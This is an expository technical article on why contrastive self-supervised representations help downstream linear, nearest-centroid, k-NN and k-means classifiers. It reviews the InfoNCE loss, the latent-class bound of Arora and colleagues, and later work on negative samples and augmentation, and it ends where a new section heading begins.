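# Why self-supervised representations help downstream classifiers, and why the theory does not carry over directly to k-means and nearest neighbours

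## Pretraining without labels and four ways to use the result

Self-supervised learning methods train a machine-learning model on unlabelled data. The training signal comes from the data itself. For example, the model might learn to recognise that two crops belong to the same photograph, or to fill in a missing word. After training, people usually keep the encoder, a function $f$ (nearly always a neural network) that turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. This vector is the embedding of $x$, and the embeddings together form the encoder's representation of the data. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while its embedding typically contains a few hundred or a few thousand.

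Pretraining without labels is attractive because labels are expensive and raw data mostly is not. In chemistry or biology, a single label can require a laboratory experiment. A classifier that works from $f(x)$ instead of $x$ may need far fewer labelled examples. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) set out to prove when this happens. They also proposed the name "contrastive learning" for the methods they analysed, which train an encoder by comparing pairs of inputs.

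### Positive pairs and negative samples

Contrastive learning needs positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that the training procedure treats as similar. These are easy to make from images, because two randomly altered copies of the same photograph form a positive pair. Each random change is called an augmentation and should preserve the picture's meaning. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) lists the usual image augmentations as cropping, resizing, rotation, colour adjustment, jitter and blurring. Those it lists for text include synonym replacement, back-translation (into another language and back), and swapping, inserting or deleting words.

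Text is harder to alter without changing its meaning, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) found that a much smaller change works better. They passed the same sentence through the encoder twice with different dropout masks, so the two embeddings differed slightly while the words stayed the same. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units. On a benchmark that compares embedding similarity with human judgements of sentence similarity, this method scored 82.5, against 75.9 for pairs made by deleting one word and at most 69 for pairs of nearby sentences. Text pairs can also come from existing records, such as a question and the passage that answers it.

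Current text models still start this way but are then trained further. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes broad contrastive pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on retrieval and then on a mixture of tasks that includes classification and clustering. Such a model has already been trained on the kind of task the theories treat as new.

With graphs, an input can be a whole graph (such as a molecule) or one node in a large network. For whole graphs, *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed four augmentations and stated the assumption behind each. Dropping some nodes assumes that the graph means the same without them. Adding or removing edges assumes that small changes in the connections don't alter the meaning, and masking node attributes assumes the same about missing attributes. Keeping only a subgraph, sampled by a random walk, assumes that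 a local part indicates something about the meaning of the whole. For single nodes, each node can be paired with others close to it in the network. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) pairs each node with the 96 nodes that score highest on personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the first node visits each of the others.

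Negative samples are inputs drawn independently of the positive pair. In practice, they are usually the other items in the same training batch. Nobody has checked their labels, so a photograph of a dog will sometimes have another dog among its negatives. This is called a class collision, and some training recipes, including the one in *Giga-Embeddings*, detect likely collisions and mask them out.

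### The InfoNCE loss, with numbers

A contrastive loss is low when positive pairs have more similar embeddings than negative samples do. One of the most widely used is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. For an input $x$ with positive partner $x^+$ and negative samples $x_1^-,\dots,x_N^-$, its now-common form is

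$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x,x_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between embeddings, usually the cosine of the angle between them, and $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature, which was a later addition. The model must identify the partner of $x$ among $N+1$ candidates. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

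Take one negative sample and embeddings in the plane: $f(x)=(1,0)$, $f(x^+)=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $f(x^-)=(0.6,\,-0.8)$. All three vectors have length one, so the cosine similarities are just the inner products, 0.8 for the positive pair and 0.6 for the negative. With $\tau=0.1$,

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{6}}=\log\left(1+e^{-2}\right)\approx 0.127,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the right answer. Swap the two candidates' embeddings and the loss rises to 2.127. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector can only guess, and its loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. The temperature sets how much a given gap in similarity counts: at $\tau=1$ the original embeddings would have a loss of 0.598, hardly better than guessing, and at the 0.02 that *Giga-Embeddings* uses the loss would be about 0.00005.

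What does an encoder learn by minimising this? Van den Oord and colleagues showed that if the exponentiated score can take any positive value, the best one is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x^+\mid x)}{p(x^+)},$$

that is, to how much more often $x^+$ turns up as the partner of $x$ than it turns up in general. So the loss teaches the encoder which inputs occur together. No class appears anywhere in the formula.

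(Some pretraining methods do without negative samples, and others have the model reconstruct hidden parts of the input. The rules below apply to their embeddings in the same way.)

### Four rules on a frozen encoder

In the standard pipeline, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes it, one follows pretraining by either fine-tuning the encoder $f$ on the labelled task or training a lightweight prediction head on its output. Fine-tuning changes $f$, so facts about the pretrained embeddings may no longer hold afterwards. Nearly all the theory concerns the cleaner setting, in which $f$ is frozen after pretraining and later steps use only its output vectors. Evaluations of leading encoders also use frozen features. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image encoder, tests its features with both linear classifiers and methods that fit no parameters.

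Write $z=f(x)$ for the embedding of a new input, and $(z_i,y_i)$ for the embedding and label of the $i$-th labelled example.

**Linear probe.** This rule gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and predicts

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\,\left(w_c^\top z+b_c\right).$$

Training fits the probe's weights and offsets to labelled embeddings, normally by minimising cross-entropy, often with a penalty on large weights. Because the boundary between any two classes is flat, a probe measures only the information a flat boundary can use, which may be less than the embedding contains. In the 2018 speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a linear probe identified 64.6% of speech sounds correctly, and a classifier with one hidden layer identified 72.5% from the same frozen embeddings.

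Theorems usually concern the best linear classifier on $f$, whereas experiments measure the one that training found, which can perform much worse. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, measured how much pretraining improved graph encoders over their untrained starting points. On one dataset, the gain was 9.6 percentage points with a briefly trained probe. It fell to 1.2 when they rescaled the embeddings so that their lengths matched before and after pretraining, even though rescaling leaves every linear boundary available. Rescaling hardly changed the results for probes that standardise their inputs first.

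In the same experiments, pretraining raised the average accuracy of a linear probe from 73.2% to 80.1% on Cora, a network of papers linked by citations. But averaging each paper's word counts with those of its neighbours, twice, gave 82.0% with no encoder at all. The usual argument for pretraining is that labels are scarce, and scarcity did favour it on some graphs. With one training label per class, the pretrained encoders beat these fixed features by 8.7 points on Cora. However, no label budget from 1 to 20 per class gave pretraining a clear lead of at least one point on four of the seven graphs, the threshold Copetti and colleagues had set beforehand.

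**Nearest-centroid classifier.** Let $\mu_c$ be the mean embedding of the labelled examples in class $c$. The rule is

$$\hat y=\arg\min_c\|z-\mu_c\|^2=\arg\max_c\left(\mu_c^\top z-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2\right).$$

Fitting this classifier only requires computing the class means, which takes labels but no optimisation. The right-hand form shows that it is a linear classifier with particular weights. Arora and colleagues use a similar mean classifier, which drops the second term and predicts $\arg\max_c \mu_c^\top z$. The two agree when all class means have the same length, and can disagree otherwise. If the means are $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the mean classifier assigns a point at the second mean to the first class, because its inner products with the two means are 3 and 1. Some papers shorten "nearest centroid" to NN, which most readers will take for the next rule.

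**k-nearest neighbours (k-NN).** Let $N_k(z)$ be the set of the $k$ labelled examples whose embeddings lie closest to $z$. They vote:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\sum_{i\in N_k(z)}\mathbf 1[y_i=c].$$

Nearest-neighbour classification uses labels but fits no parameters. It only requires storing the labelled embeddings and choosing $k$. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which for unit vectors gives the same ordering of neighbours as Euclidean distance, because $\|u-v\|^2=2-2u^\top v$.

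Published k-NN scores may come from slightly different rules. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses an unweighted majority vote and reports the better of $k=10$ and $k=20$. *Growing to See* (2026) weights each neighbour's vote by $e^{s/0.07}$, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the query, so a neighbour at similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one at 0.8. It reports the best of four values of $k$ up to 200.

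**k-means.** The last rule ignores labels. Given unlabelled embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a number of groups $K$, it looks for centres $m_1,\dots,m_K$ and an assignment $a(i)$ of each point to a group that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i-m_{a(i)}\|^2 .$$

K-means fits the centres and the assignment of points to them. The usual algorithm alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its points, until nothing changes. The result may not be the true minimum of the k-means objective, which is NP-hard to find in general, so a theorem about the minimiser does not necessarily apply to the algorithm's output. The groups have no class names, so an evaluator scores them afterwards by matching groups to classes in the way that agrees best with the labels.

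### What a guarantee looks like

A downstream guarantee has the following form. If the pretraining loss is low, and if some assumption ties the unlabelled data to the labels, then a named rule applied to the embeddings makes few errors. In the theorem of Arora and colleagues the tie is that both members of a positive pair come from the same unobserved class, and the result has the shape

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\alpha\,L_{\text{un}}(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Gen}_M+\delta\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

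The left side is the loss of a linear classifier on the learned encoder $\hat f$, averaged over classification tasks. $L_{\text{un}}$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal F$ is the set of encoders considered in training, and $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\delta$ are constants that depend on how common the classes are. The inequality holds for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, including the one with the lowest contrastive loss. So if any encoder in the set has a low contrastive loss and the constants are small, a linear classifier on the learned encoder will also have a low average loss.

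The term $\mathrm{Gen}_M$ accounts for the error from having only $M$ training samples, and it goes to zero as $M$ grows. The rate depends on the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by how well its members can match random plus and minus signs.

In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of trained networks into approximation error (the class contains no good function), statistical error (the sample is finite) and optimisation error (training stopped short of the best fit). The inequality above accounts for approximation error through $L_{\text{un}}(f)$ and statistical error through $\mathrm{Gen}_M$. It sets optimisation error to zero because $\hat f$ is defined as the exact minimiser of the loss on the sample, which training a deep network is not guaranteed to find.

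A recent result on graphs keeps the third error in view. Chen, Wang and He (2026), in *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection*, study encoders that learn by predicting hidden edges. Their data model is the stochastic block model, in which each node belongs to a hidden community and the two communities involved fix the probability of an edge. Roughly, the share of nodes that a linear classifier puts in the wrong community is at most

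$$\frac{C}{\Delta^2}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}\right)+\text{a term of order }\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\,,$$

up to logarithmic factors, for a graph of $n$ nodes. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the optimisation and approximation errors in predicting edges, and $\Delta$ measures how differently the communities connect. When two communities connect in nearly the same way, $\Delta$ is close to zero and the bound is useless, as it should be.

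Every theorem of this kind needs the middle ingredient. Suppose a fair coin decides each label, regardless of the input. Then $f(x)$ carries no information about the label of a new $x$, and any rule that uses $f(x)$ is right half the time on average, however well pretraining went. Chen and colleagues make this argument for graphs, but it does not depend on the data being graphs.

The label can also depend on a feature that augmentation changes. If augmentation alters colours at random and the task is to tell red cars from blue ones, some positive pairs will join a red car to a blue one, and the loss rewards the encoder for discarding colour. Yuning You and colleagues found a similar problem with graphs. Adding and removing edges made useful positive pairs for social networks but harmful ones for some molecules, where a changed bond can mean a different compound.

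*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives a bound for linear classifiers that needs no extra assumption about the data, but a low contrastive loss ensures a low classification loss only if another quantity in the bound, the internal discrepancy, is also small. This quantity takes the place of an assumption about how the data relate to the labels. Whiteley leaves labels out and proves that with $N$ negative samples the InfoNCE loss is within order $1/N$ of a measure of how far similarity search with the learned embeddings departs from an ideal search, where the positive pairs define what counts as similar. This result is about retrieval, and drawing a conclusion about classification error from it would require a further assumption about labels.

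Which of the four rules a theorem covers matters as much as what it assumes. Most of the theorems are about a linear classifier, which can stretch or ignore the distances that k-NN and k-means depend on.

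## Latent classes and the guarantee of Arora et al.

Arora and colleagues call the unobserved classes behind the positive pairs latent classes, and they build the downstream tasks from the same classes.

### The model

Suppose there are $C$ latent classes. Class $c$ has a frequency $\rho(c)$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal D_c$ over inputs. For the class "dog", $\mathcal D_c$ gives high probability to pictures containing dogs. Classes may overlap, so a picture of a dog beside a tree can come from "dog" or from "tree". Each $\mathcal D_c$ can have any shape.

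With one negative sample, each training example arises in two steps:

1. Draw a class $c^+$ according to $\rho$, then draw $x$ and $x^+$ independently from $\mathcal D_{c^+}$.
2. Draw another class $c^-$ according to $\rho$, without regard to $c^+$, then draw the negative sample $x^-$ from $\mathcal D_{c^-}$.

The training procedure receives the three inputs but not their classes. A downstream task consists of two different classes, picked according to $\rho$, with equally many examples of each. A linear classifier has to use $f(x)$ to distinguish the two classes. The guarantee is about the average over all such tasks, so the classifier can still confuse two similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, when its average performance is good.

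The strongest assumption is that $x$ and $x^+$ are independent given their class. Two crops of one photograph violate it because they share a particular dog and sofa as well as the class "dog". The proof below uses this assumption in only one step.

Both losses apply the same function $\ell$ to a margin $v$, which is positive when the right answer scores higher. Arora and colleagues allow the hinge loss, $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$, or the logistic loss, $\ell(v)=\log_2(1+e^{-v})$. Both functions are convex, both equal 1 at $v=0$, and both exceed 1 when $v$ is negative, so the average loss is never smaller than the error rate. The pretraining loss is

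$$L_{\text{un}}(f)=\mathbb E\left[\ell\left(f(x)^\top\left(f(x^+)-f(x^-)\right)\right)\right].$$

With the logistic function this is InfoNCE with one negative sample and temperature 1, apart from the base of the logarithm.

### From random samples to class means

The mean classifier compares $f(x)$ with the mean embeddings $\mu_{c^+}$ and $\mu_{c^-}$ of the two classes. Its loss on an input from class $c^+$ is therefore $\ell(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-}))$. This is the pretraining loss with class means in place of the two random embeddings, and the proof only has to show that this replacement cannot increase the loss.

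The proof uses Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb E[\ell(v)]\ge \ell(\mathbb E[v])$ for any convex function $\ell$. For example, if a margin is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, its average hinge loss is 0.5, while the hinge loss at its mean of 1 is 0.

Fix the two classes and $x$, and let only $x^+$ and $x^-$ vary. Because $x^+$ is independent of $x$ given the class, the average of $f(x^+)$ is $\mu_{c^+}$ whichever $x$ came up. This is where the independence assumption enters. Jensen's inequality gives

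$$\mathbb E_{x^+,x^-}\left[\ell\left(f(x)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\right)\right]\;\ge\;\ell\left(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\right).$$

Now average over $x$ and the classes. With probability $\tau=\sum_c\rho(c)^2$ the two classes coincide. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the temperature in InfoNCE; from here on it always means the collision probability.) The means then cancel, the margin is 0 and the loss is 1. Otherwise the two classes form a proper binary task, on which the average loss of the mean classifier is $L^{\mu}_{\text{sup}}(f)$. So

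$$L_{\text{un}}(f)\;\ge\;\tau+(1-\tau)\,L^{\mu}_{\text{sup}}(f).$$

Rearranging, and noting that the best linear classifier does at least as well as the mean classifier, gives the central lemma:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(f)\;\le\;L^{\mu}_{\text{sup}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{un}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

If there are 100 equally frequent classes, so that $\tau=0.01$, and pretraining reaches $L_{\text{un}}=0.2$, the bound is $(0.2-0.01)/0.99\approx0.192$. The mean classifier then gets at most about 19% of examples wrong, averaged over pairs of classes. The bound subtracts $\tau$ because collisions have an average loss of at least 1 under every encoder, so that part of the loss doesn't indicate poor classification.

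The lemma holds for each fixed encoder. To cover the encoder $\hat f$ that training picks from $M$ samples, Arora and colleagues add $\mathrm{Gen}_M/(1-\tau)$ to the right side, after which $L_{\text{un}}(f)$ can be the loss of any encoder $f$ in the set $\mathcal F$. If no embedding is longer than $R$, then $\mathrm{Gen}_M$ is of order

$$\frac{R\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F)}{M}+R^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{M}},$$

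where $\mathcal R_S(\mathcal F)$ is the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the training sample and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Here $M$ counts unlabelled examples. In other words, unlabelled data pay for the flexibility of the network, and the mean classifier needs labels only to estimate one vector per class.

### The price of class collisions

Can $L_{\text{un}}$ actually become small? Split it by whether the negative sample shares the class of the positive pair:

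$$L_{\text{un}}(f)=\tau L^{=}_{\text{un}}(f)+(1-\tau)L^{\neq}_{\text{un}}(f).$$

A good encoder can drive $L^{\neq}_{\text{un}}$ to zero under the hinge loss. But $L^{=}_{\text{un}}$ is never below 1, and it can be far above 1, because in a collision the loss asks the encoder to rank one member of a class above another for no reason. The margin then averages zero, and its typical size depends on how widely the class spreads out in embedding space. Arora and colleagues measure this spread by

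$$s(f)=\sum_{c}\frac{\rho(c)^2}{\tau}\,\sigma_c\,m_c.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the embeddings of class $c$ in the direction where they vary most, and $m_c$ is their average length. The weight $\rho(c)^2/\tau$ is the share of all collisions that happen within class $c$. Arora and colleagues prove that $L^{=}_{\text{un}}(f)\le 1+c's(f)$ for a constant $c'$, and substituting this into the lemma gives their Theorem 4.5:

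$$L_{\text{sup}}(\hat f)\;\le\;L^{\neq}_{\text{un}}(f)+\beta\,s(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Gen}_M\quad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal F,$$

with $\beta=c'\tau/(1-\tau)$ and $\eta=1/(1-\tau)$.

For the hinge loss, their proof gives $c'=\sqrt2$. That makes $\beta$ about 0.014 with 100 equally frequent classes, 0.16 with ten and 1.4 with two. Embeddings of length one have $s(f)\le1$, so collisions add little to the bound when there is one negative sample and many classes. The condition on $\mathcal F$ is also fairly mild, since $\mathcal F$ only has to contain one encoder that separates the classes and keeps each of them tight. The trained encoder then has a low classification loss, but it need not keep the classes tight, which will matter for distance-based methods.

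### When training prefers a useless encoder

Arora and colleagues give two counterexamples to the stronger claim that the learned encoder classifies nearly as well as the best encoder in $\mathcal F$. Each has two equally frequent classes and only two encoders to choose from. The encoder $f_0$ maps every input to the origin, so it is useless for classification, and its hinge loss in pretraining is exactly 1. The encoder $f_1$ separates the classes perfectly, but training selects $f_0$ instead. The numbers below are illustrative.

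In one example each class contains a single input. Let $f_1$ map them to $(10,1)$ and $(5,-1)$. The sign of the second coordinate separates the classes, so a linear classifier can give the first coordinate zero weight and make no errors. But the pretraining loss uses whole inner products, which the first coordinate dominates. The point $(5,-1)$ has inner product 49 with the other class and only 26 with itself, which gives a hinge loss of 24. The pretraining loss is 6.5 for $f_1$ and 1 for $f_0$. Here $L^{\neq}_{\text{un}}$ is large and $s(f_1)$ is zero.

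The other example has two inputs per class. Let $f_1$ map one class to $(6,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the other to $(0,6)$ and $(0,2)$. Now even the mean classifier has zero hinge loss, and so does every contrast between different classes. The pretraining loss therefore comes entirely from collisions. For example, when $x$ and $x^-$ both map to $(6,0)$ and $x^+$ maps to $(2,0)$, the margin is $-24$ and the loss is 25. The average pretraining loss is 2.375, again worse than the constant encoder's. This time $s(f_1)$ is the large term in the theorem.

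Both examples use embeddings of very unequal length and a set $\mathcal F$ with no good alternative. If $f_1$ rescales every embedding to length one, it beats a constant encoder in both cases, though only narrowly in the first (0.98 against 1). Arora et al. also prove a partial version of the stronger result. It requires an encoder whose mean classifier separates the classes by a wide margin and whose embeddings are sub-Gaussian within each class, meaning that large deviations from the mean are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. The margin must be wider when the embeddings are longer or more spread out.

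### Experiments with pairs made from labels

To test the theory under its own assumptions, Arora and colleagues made positive pairs by drawing two examples with the same label. The training data therefore depended on class labels, although they call the resulting encoders unsupervised. They used two datasets. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Wiki-3029, which they built themselves, has 200 sentences from each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles, and the task is to identify which article a sentence comes from. They trained a convolutional network with 100 outputs on the images, using four negatives, and a recurrent network with 300 outputs on the text, using eight. For comparison, they trained the same networks with ordinary supervised learning.

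Percentage accuracy, averaged over random tasks, was as follows.

| Task | Encoder trained with labels, mean classifier | Contrastive encoder, trained linear classifier | Contrastive encoder, mean classifier | Contrastive encoder, means of 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 classes | 95.9 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 classes | 89.8 | 80.9 | 79.4 | 75.7 |
| Wiki-3029, 2 classes | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
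| Wiki-3029, 10 classes | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 83.5 |

The mean classifier comes within about 1.5 points of the trained linear classifier in every row, so basing the theory on the mean classifier sacrifices little accuracy here. For binary tasks, five labelled examples per class are almost enough. On text, the contrastive encoder performs about as well as the one trained on labels.

On images, the contrastive encoder falls behind the encoder trained with labels as the number of classes grows. On all 100 CIFAR classes at once, a task the theorem does not cover, a trained linear classifier on the contrastive encoder reached only 36.9%, against 69.9% for the mean classifier on the encoder trained with labels. Doing well on average over pairs of classes is much easier than classifying 100 classes well. With only a tenth of the labels, the order reversed, and the contrastive encoder's mean classifier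 beat a network trained on those labels alone by almost 4 points on the 100-way task. Some of that advantage must come from the labels used to form the pairs.

Arora and colleagues also used the proof to design a better loss. If Jensen's inequality loses accuracy because single samples stand in for class means, averaging several samples should lose less. They therefore contrasted $x$ with the mean embedding of a block of $b$ similar inputs and the mean of a block of $b$ negatives, and proved that the resulting bound is at least as tight. Increasing $b$ from 2 to 10 raised binary accuracy from 88.1% to 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.6% to 97.7% on Wiki-3029. They also pretrained on sentences from unlabelled IMDb film reviews, so no sentiment labels could leak into the pairs. When used to classify reviews as positive or negative, their method scored 89.2% to 89.7%, depending on $b$, against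 at most 87.7% for an earlier method with the same network.

### Do many negative samples hurt?

With $N$ negatives and $C$ equally frequent classes, the chance that at least one negative has the same class as the positive pair is $\tau_N=1-(1-1/C)^N$. The factor $1/(1-\tau)$ in the bound becomes $1/(1-\tau_N)$, which grows exponentially with $N$. For ten classes, it is about 29 with 32 negatives and about $3\times10^{23}$ with 512.

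Arora and colleagues suspected that this reflects a real effect. They gave examples where training with more negatives produces a worse encoder. This can happen even with far fewer negatives than classes, if the encoder can only sort the classes into a few clusters. In their experiments, too, adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

Experiments seemed to conflict with the 2019 analysis, whose bound deteriorates as the number of negatives $N$ grows. SimCLR, a 2020 method that contrasts augmented images within large batches, gave its best linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 511 negatives, although the dataset has only ten classes. Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, noted this conflict and argued that the 2019 analysis uses the probability of the wrong event. To classify among ten classes,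 an encoder has to separate each class from the nine others at once, so what matters is whether the sampled classes cover all ten. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to get every coupon. With ten classes and 32 negatives, only about 3% of training examples are free of collisions, but in about 72% the positive and negative classes together cover all ten. Their bound uses the coverage probability instead of the collision-free probability, so it no longer deteriorates as $N$ grows. It is uninformative when there are too few negatives to cover every class.

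Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, kept both effects in their bound, which improves and then worsens as $N$ grows. Its multiplier is smallest when $N$ is close to the number of classes. They illustrate the trade-off with two encoders. One merges the classes in pairs, which makes it bad for classification. The other separates all classes but puts the two inputs of each class at lengths $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ along that class's axis.

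With 100 classes and $\epsilon=0.1$, the merging encoder has a loss of 0.02 for one negative, and the separating encoder has a loss of about 0.06. Training therefore picks the merging encoder, which is the wrong one, because a single negative seldom comes from the merged partner class. With ten negatives, the losses are 0.18 and about 0.15, so training picks the separating encoder. As the number of negatives $N$ grows without limit, the losses approach 1 and 1.1, and training picks the merging encoder again.

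A bound that gets worse is not evidence that the encoder does, however. Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, showed how much of the apparent damage came from the proofs. The idea is easiest to see with very many negatives and equally frequent classes. In InfoNCE at temperature 1, the sum over negatives is then close to $N$ times the average of $e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)}$ over all the data. Applying Jensen's inequality within each class,

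$$N\,\mathbb E_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)}\right]\;\ge\;\frac NC\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f(x)^\top\mu_c}.$$

The sum on the right is the denominator of the mean classifier's cross-entropy loss, and it includes a term for the true class. Estimating that term requires negatives from the positive's own class. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes the same point by treating the negatives as a Monte Carlo estimate, to which samples from every class contribute.

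For any $N$ and equally frequent classes, Bao and colleagues prove that

$$L^{\mu}_{\text{sup}}(f)\;\le\;L_{\text{un}}(f)+\ln\frac CN+2\ln\cosh(R^2),$$

with natural logarithms and embeddings no longer than $R$. The pretraining loss itself grows roughly like $\ln N$, and the term $\ln(C/N)$ offsets that growth. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. In the comparison below, the numbers are what multiplies the contrastive loss when there are ten equally frequent classes, after Bao and colleagues put all four bounds into a common form.

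| Bound | $N=4$ | $N=32$ | $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | does not apply | 41 | $3\times10^{23}$ |
| Nozawa and Sato | does not apply | 2.8 | 2 |
| Ash and colleagues | 40 | 116 | $5\times10^{23}$ |
| Bao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the last bound is loose in absolute terms, though it gets the trend right. For embeddings of length one, the upper and lower bounds stay about 1.74 apart however many negatives there are, a large gap given that guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only $\ln 10\approx2.30$.

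All these bounds hold for every encoder, whereas training aims to find the one with the lowest loss. Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, studied that encoder directly. They assume that the classes don't overlap and are equally frequent, and that embeddings have length one. Their proof first replaces all embeddings in a class by one of them, chosen at random, and shows that on average this doesn't raise the loss. The problem then reduces to placing $C$ unit vectors, one for each class. Their pairwise inner products cannot average less than $-1/(C-1)$, and for a given average, the loss is lowest when they are all equal, by convexity.

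The best encoder therefore maps each class to a single point and spaces the points evenly. This arrangement is the same for every $N$, so extra negatives do no harm. The two-encoder example of Ash and colleagues does not contradict this, since a freely chosen encoder would put both inputs of a class at the same point.

For unequal class frequencies, Awasthi and colleagues only conjecture that more negatives never hurt. In their simulations, the classification loss fell steadily with $N$ in 22 of 28 settings. They attribute the other six results to numerical error. They may be right, but the conjecture remains unproven.

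Real networks only partly reach the ideal arrangement. Awasthi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with same-label pairs. The average cosine similarity between its class means was 0.003, close to the predicted $-0.01$, but a typical embedding made an angle of about 42 degrees with its class mean, where the theory predicts zero.

Experiments on $N$ have given mixed results. Ash and colleagues varied $N$ separately from the batch size, whereas most earlier work had changed the two together. On Wiki-3029, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives and fell slowly after an optimum that grew with the number of classes. Excluding same-class negatives removed most of the fall. On photographs of house numbers, with same-label pairs, $N$ hardly mattered.

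Bao and colleagues found that using more negatives improved accuracy or left it level on Wiki-3029 but reduced it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Awasthi and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising up to 512 negatives. Both teams used labels to form their CIFAR pairs. Nozawa and Sato formed pairs from augmented images instead, and raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.0% to 87.7% by going from 31 to 511 negatives, but they also raised the learning rate in proportion.

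Awasthi and colleagues put the declines in earlier experiments at only 1 to 2 points, which could be training noise. The large penalty in the 2019 bound does not appear in any of these results, and any smaller penalty seems to depend on the data and the training procedure.

### When both halves of a pair come from one image

Nearly all of this work still assumes that $x$ and $x^+$ are independent given their class. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends this assumption by making the latent classes finer than the labels, for example one specific type of car instead of "car". Two pictures from a fine class have less in common beyond the class itself.

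The defence has a cost, which is clearest if one pushes it to the limit. Let every original image be its own latent class. Two random augmentations of it are then exactly independent given the class, collisions all but disappear, and the theorem applies without any approximation. But its downstream tasks now consist of telling augmentations of one image from augmentations of another, and it implies nothing about dogs and cats. Some further assumption has to connect different images of the same kind. (The augmentation graph, the subject of a later section, is one way to state it.)

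Nozawa and Sato do model augmentation, by drawing one image and augmenting it twice. Their bound contains an extra term that compares the mean embedding of the image's augmentations with the mean embedding of its class. On CIFAR-10, they measured this term at between $-1.16$ and $-1.19$ for every $N$ they tried, and then treated it as a constant. That is reasonable for studying $N$, but it doesn't address which augmentations work.

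Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, took up that question. They replace the constant by two distances in embedding space:

$$L^{\mu}_{\text{sup}}\le\frac{1}{1-\tau_N}\Big[L_{\text{un}}-\tau_N\,\mathbb E\log(\mathrm{Col}+1)+d_{\text{class}}+5\,d_{\text{image}}\Big].$$

$\mathrm{Col}$ is the number of negatives that collide with the positive pair. $d_{\text{class}}$ is the average distance from the embedding of an augmented image to the closest embedding among the augmentations of another image of the same class. $d_{\text{image}}$ is the largest distance between the embeddings of two augmentations of one image, averaged over images. If the embedding of each original image is the average of its augmentations' embeddings, the factor 5 drops to 1.

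Stronger augmentation reduces $d_{\text{class}}$ but increases $d_{\text{image}}$. Tight crops from two different cars may both show only a wheel, while two tight crops from the same photograph may show a wheel and a patch of sky. Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different crop sizes and probabilities of colour distortion. The settings with the smallest sum of the two distances gave the best linear-probe accuracy.

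That is useful for choosing augmentations, but the bound is too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee because it keeps the collision factor from 2019. With 100 classes and 1,000 negatives, that factor, $1/(1-\tau_N)$, is about 23,000. Cui and colleagues note that the collision terms from the later bounds could replace it.

### When the downstream classes change

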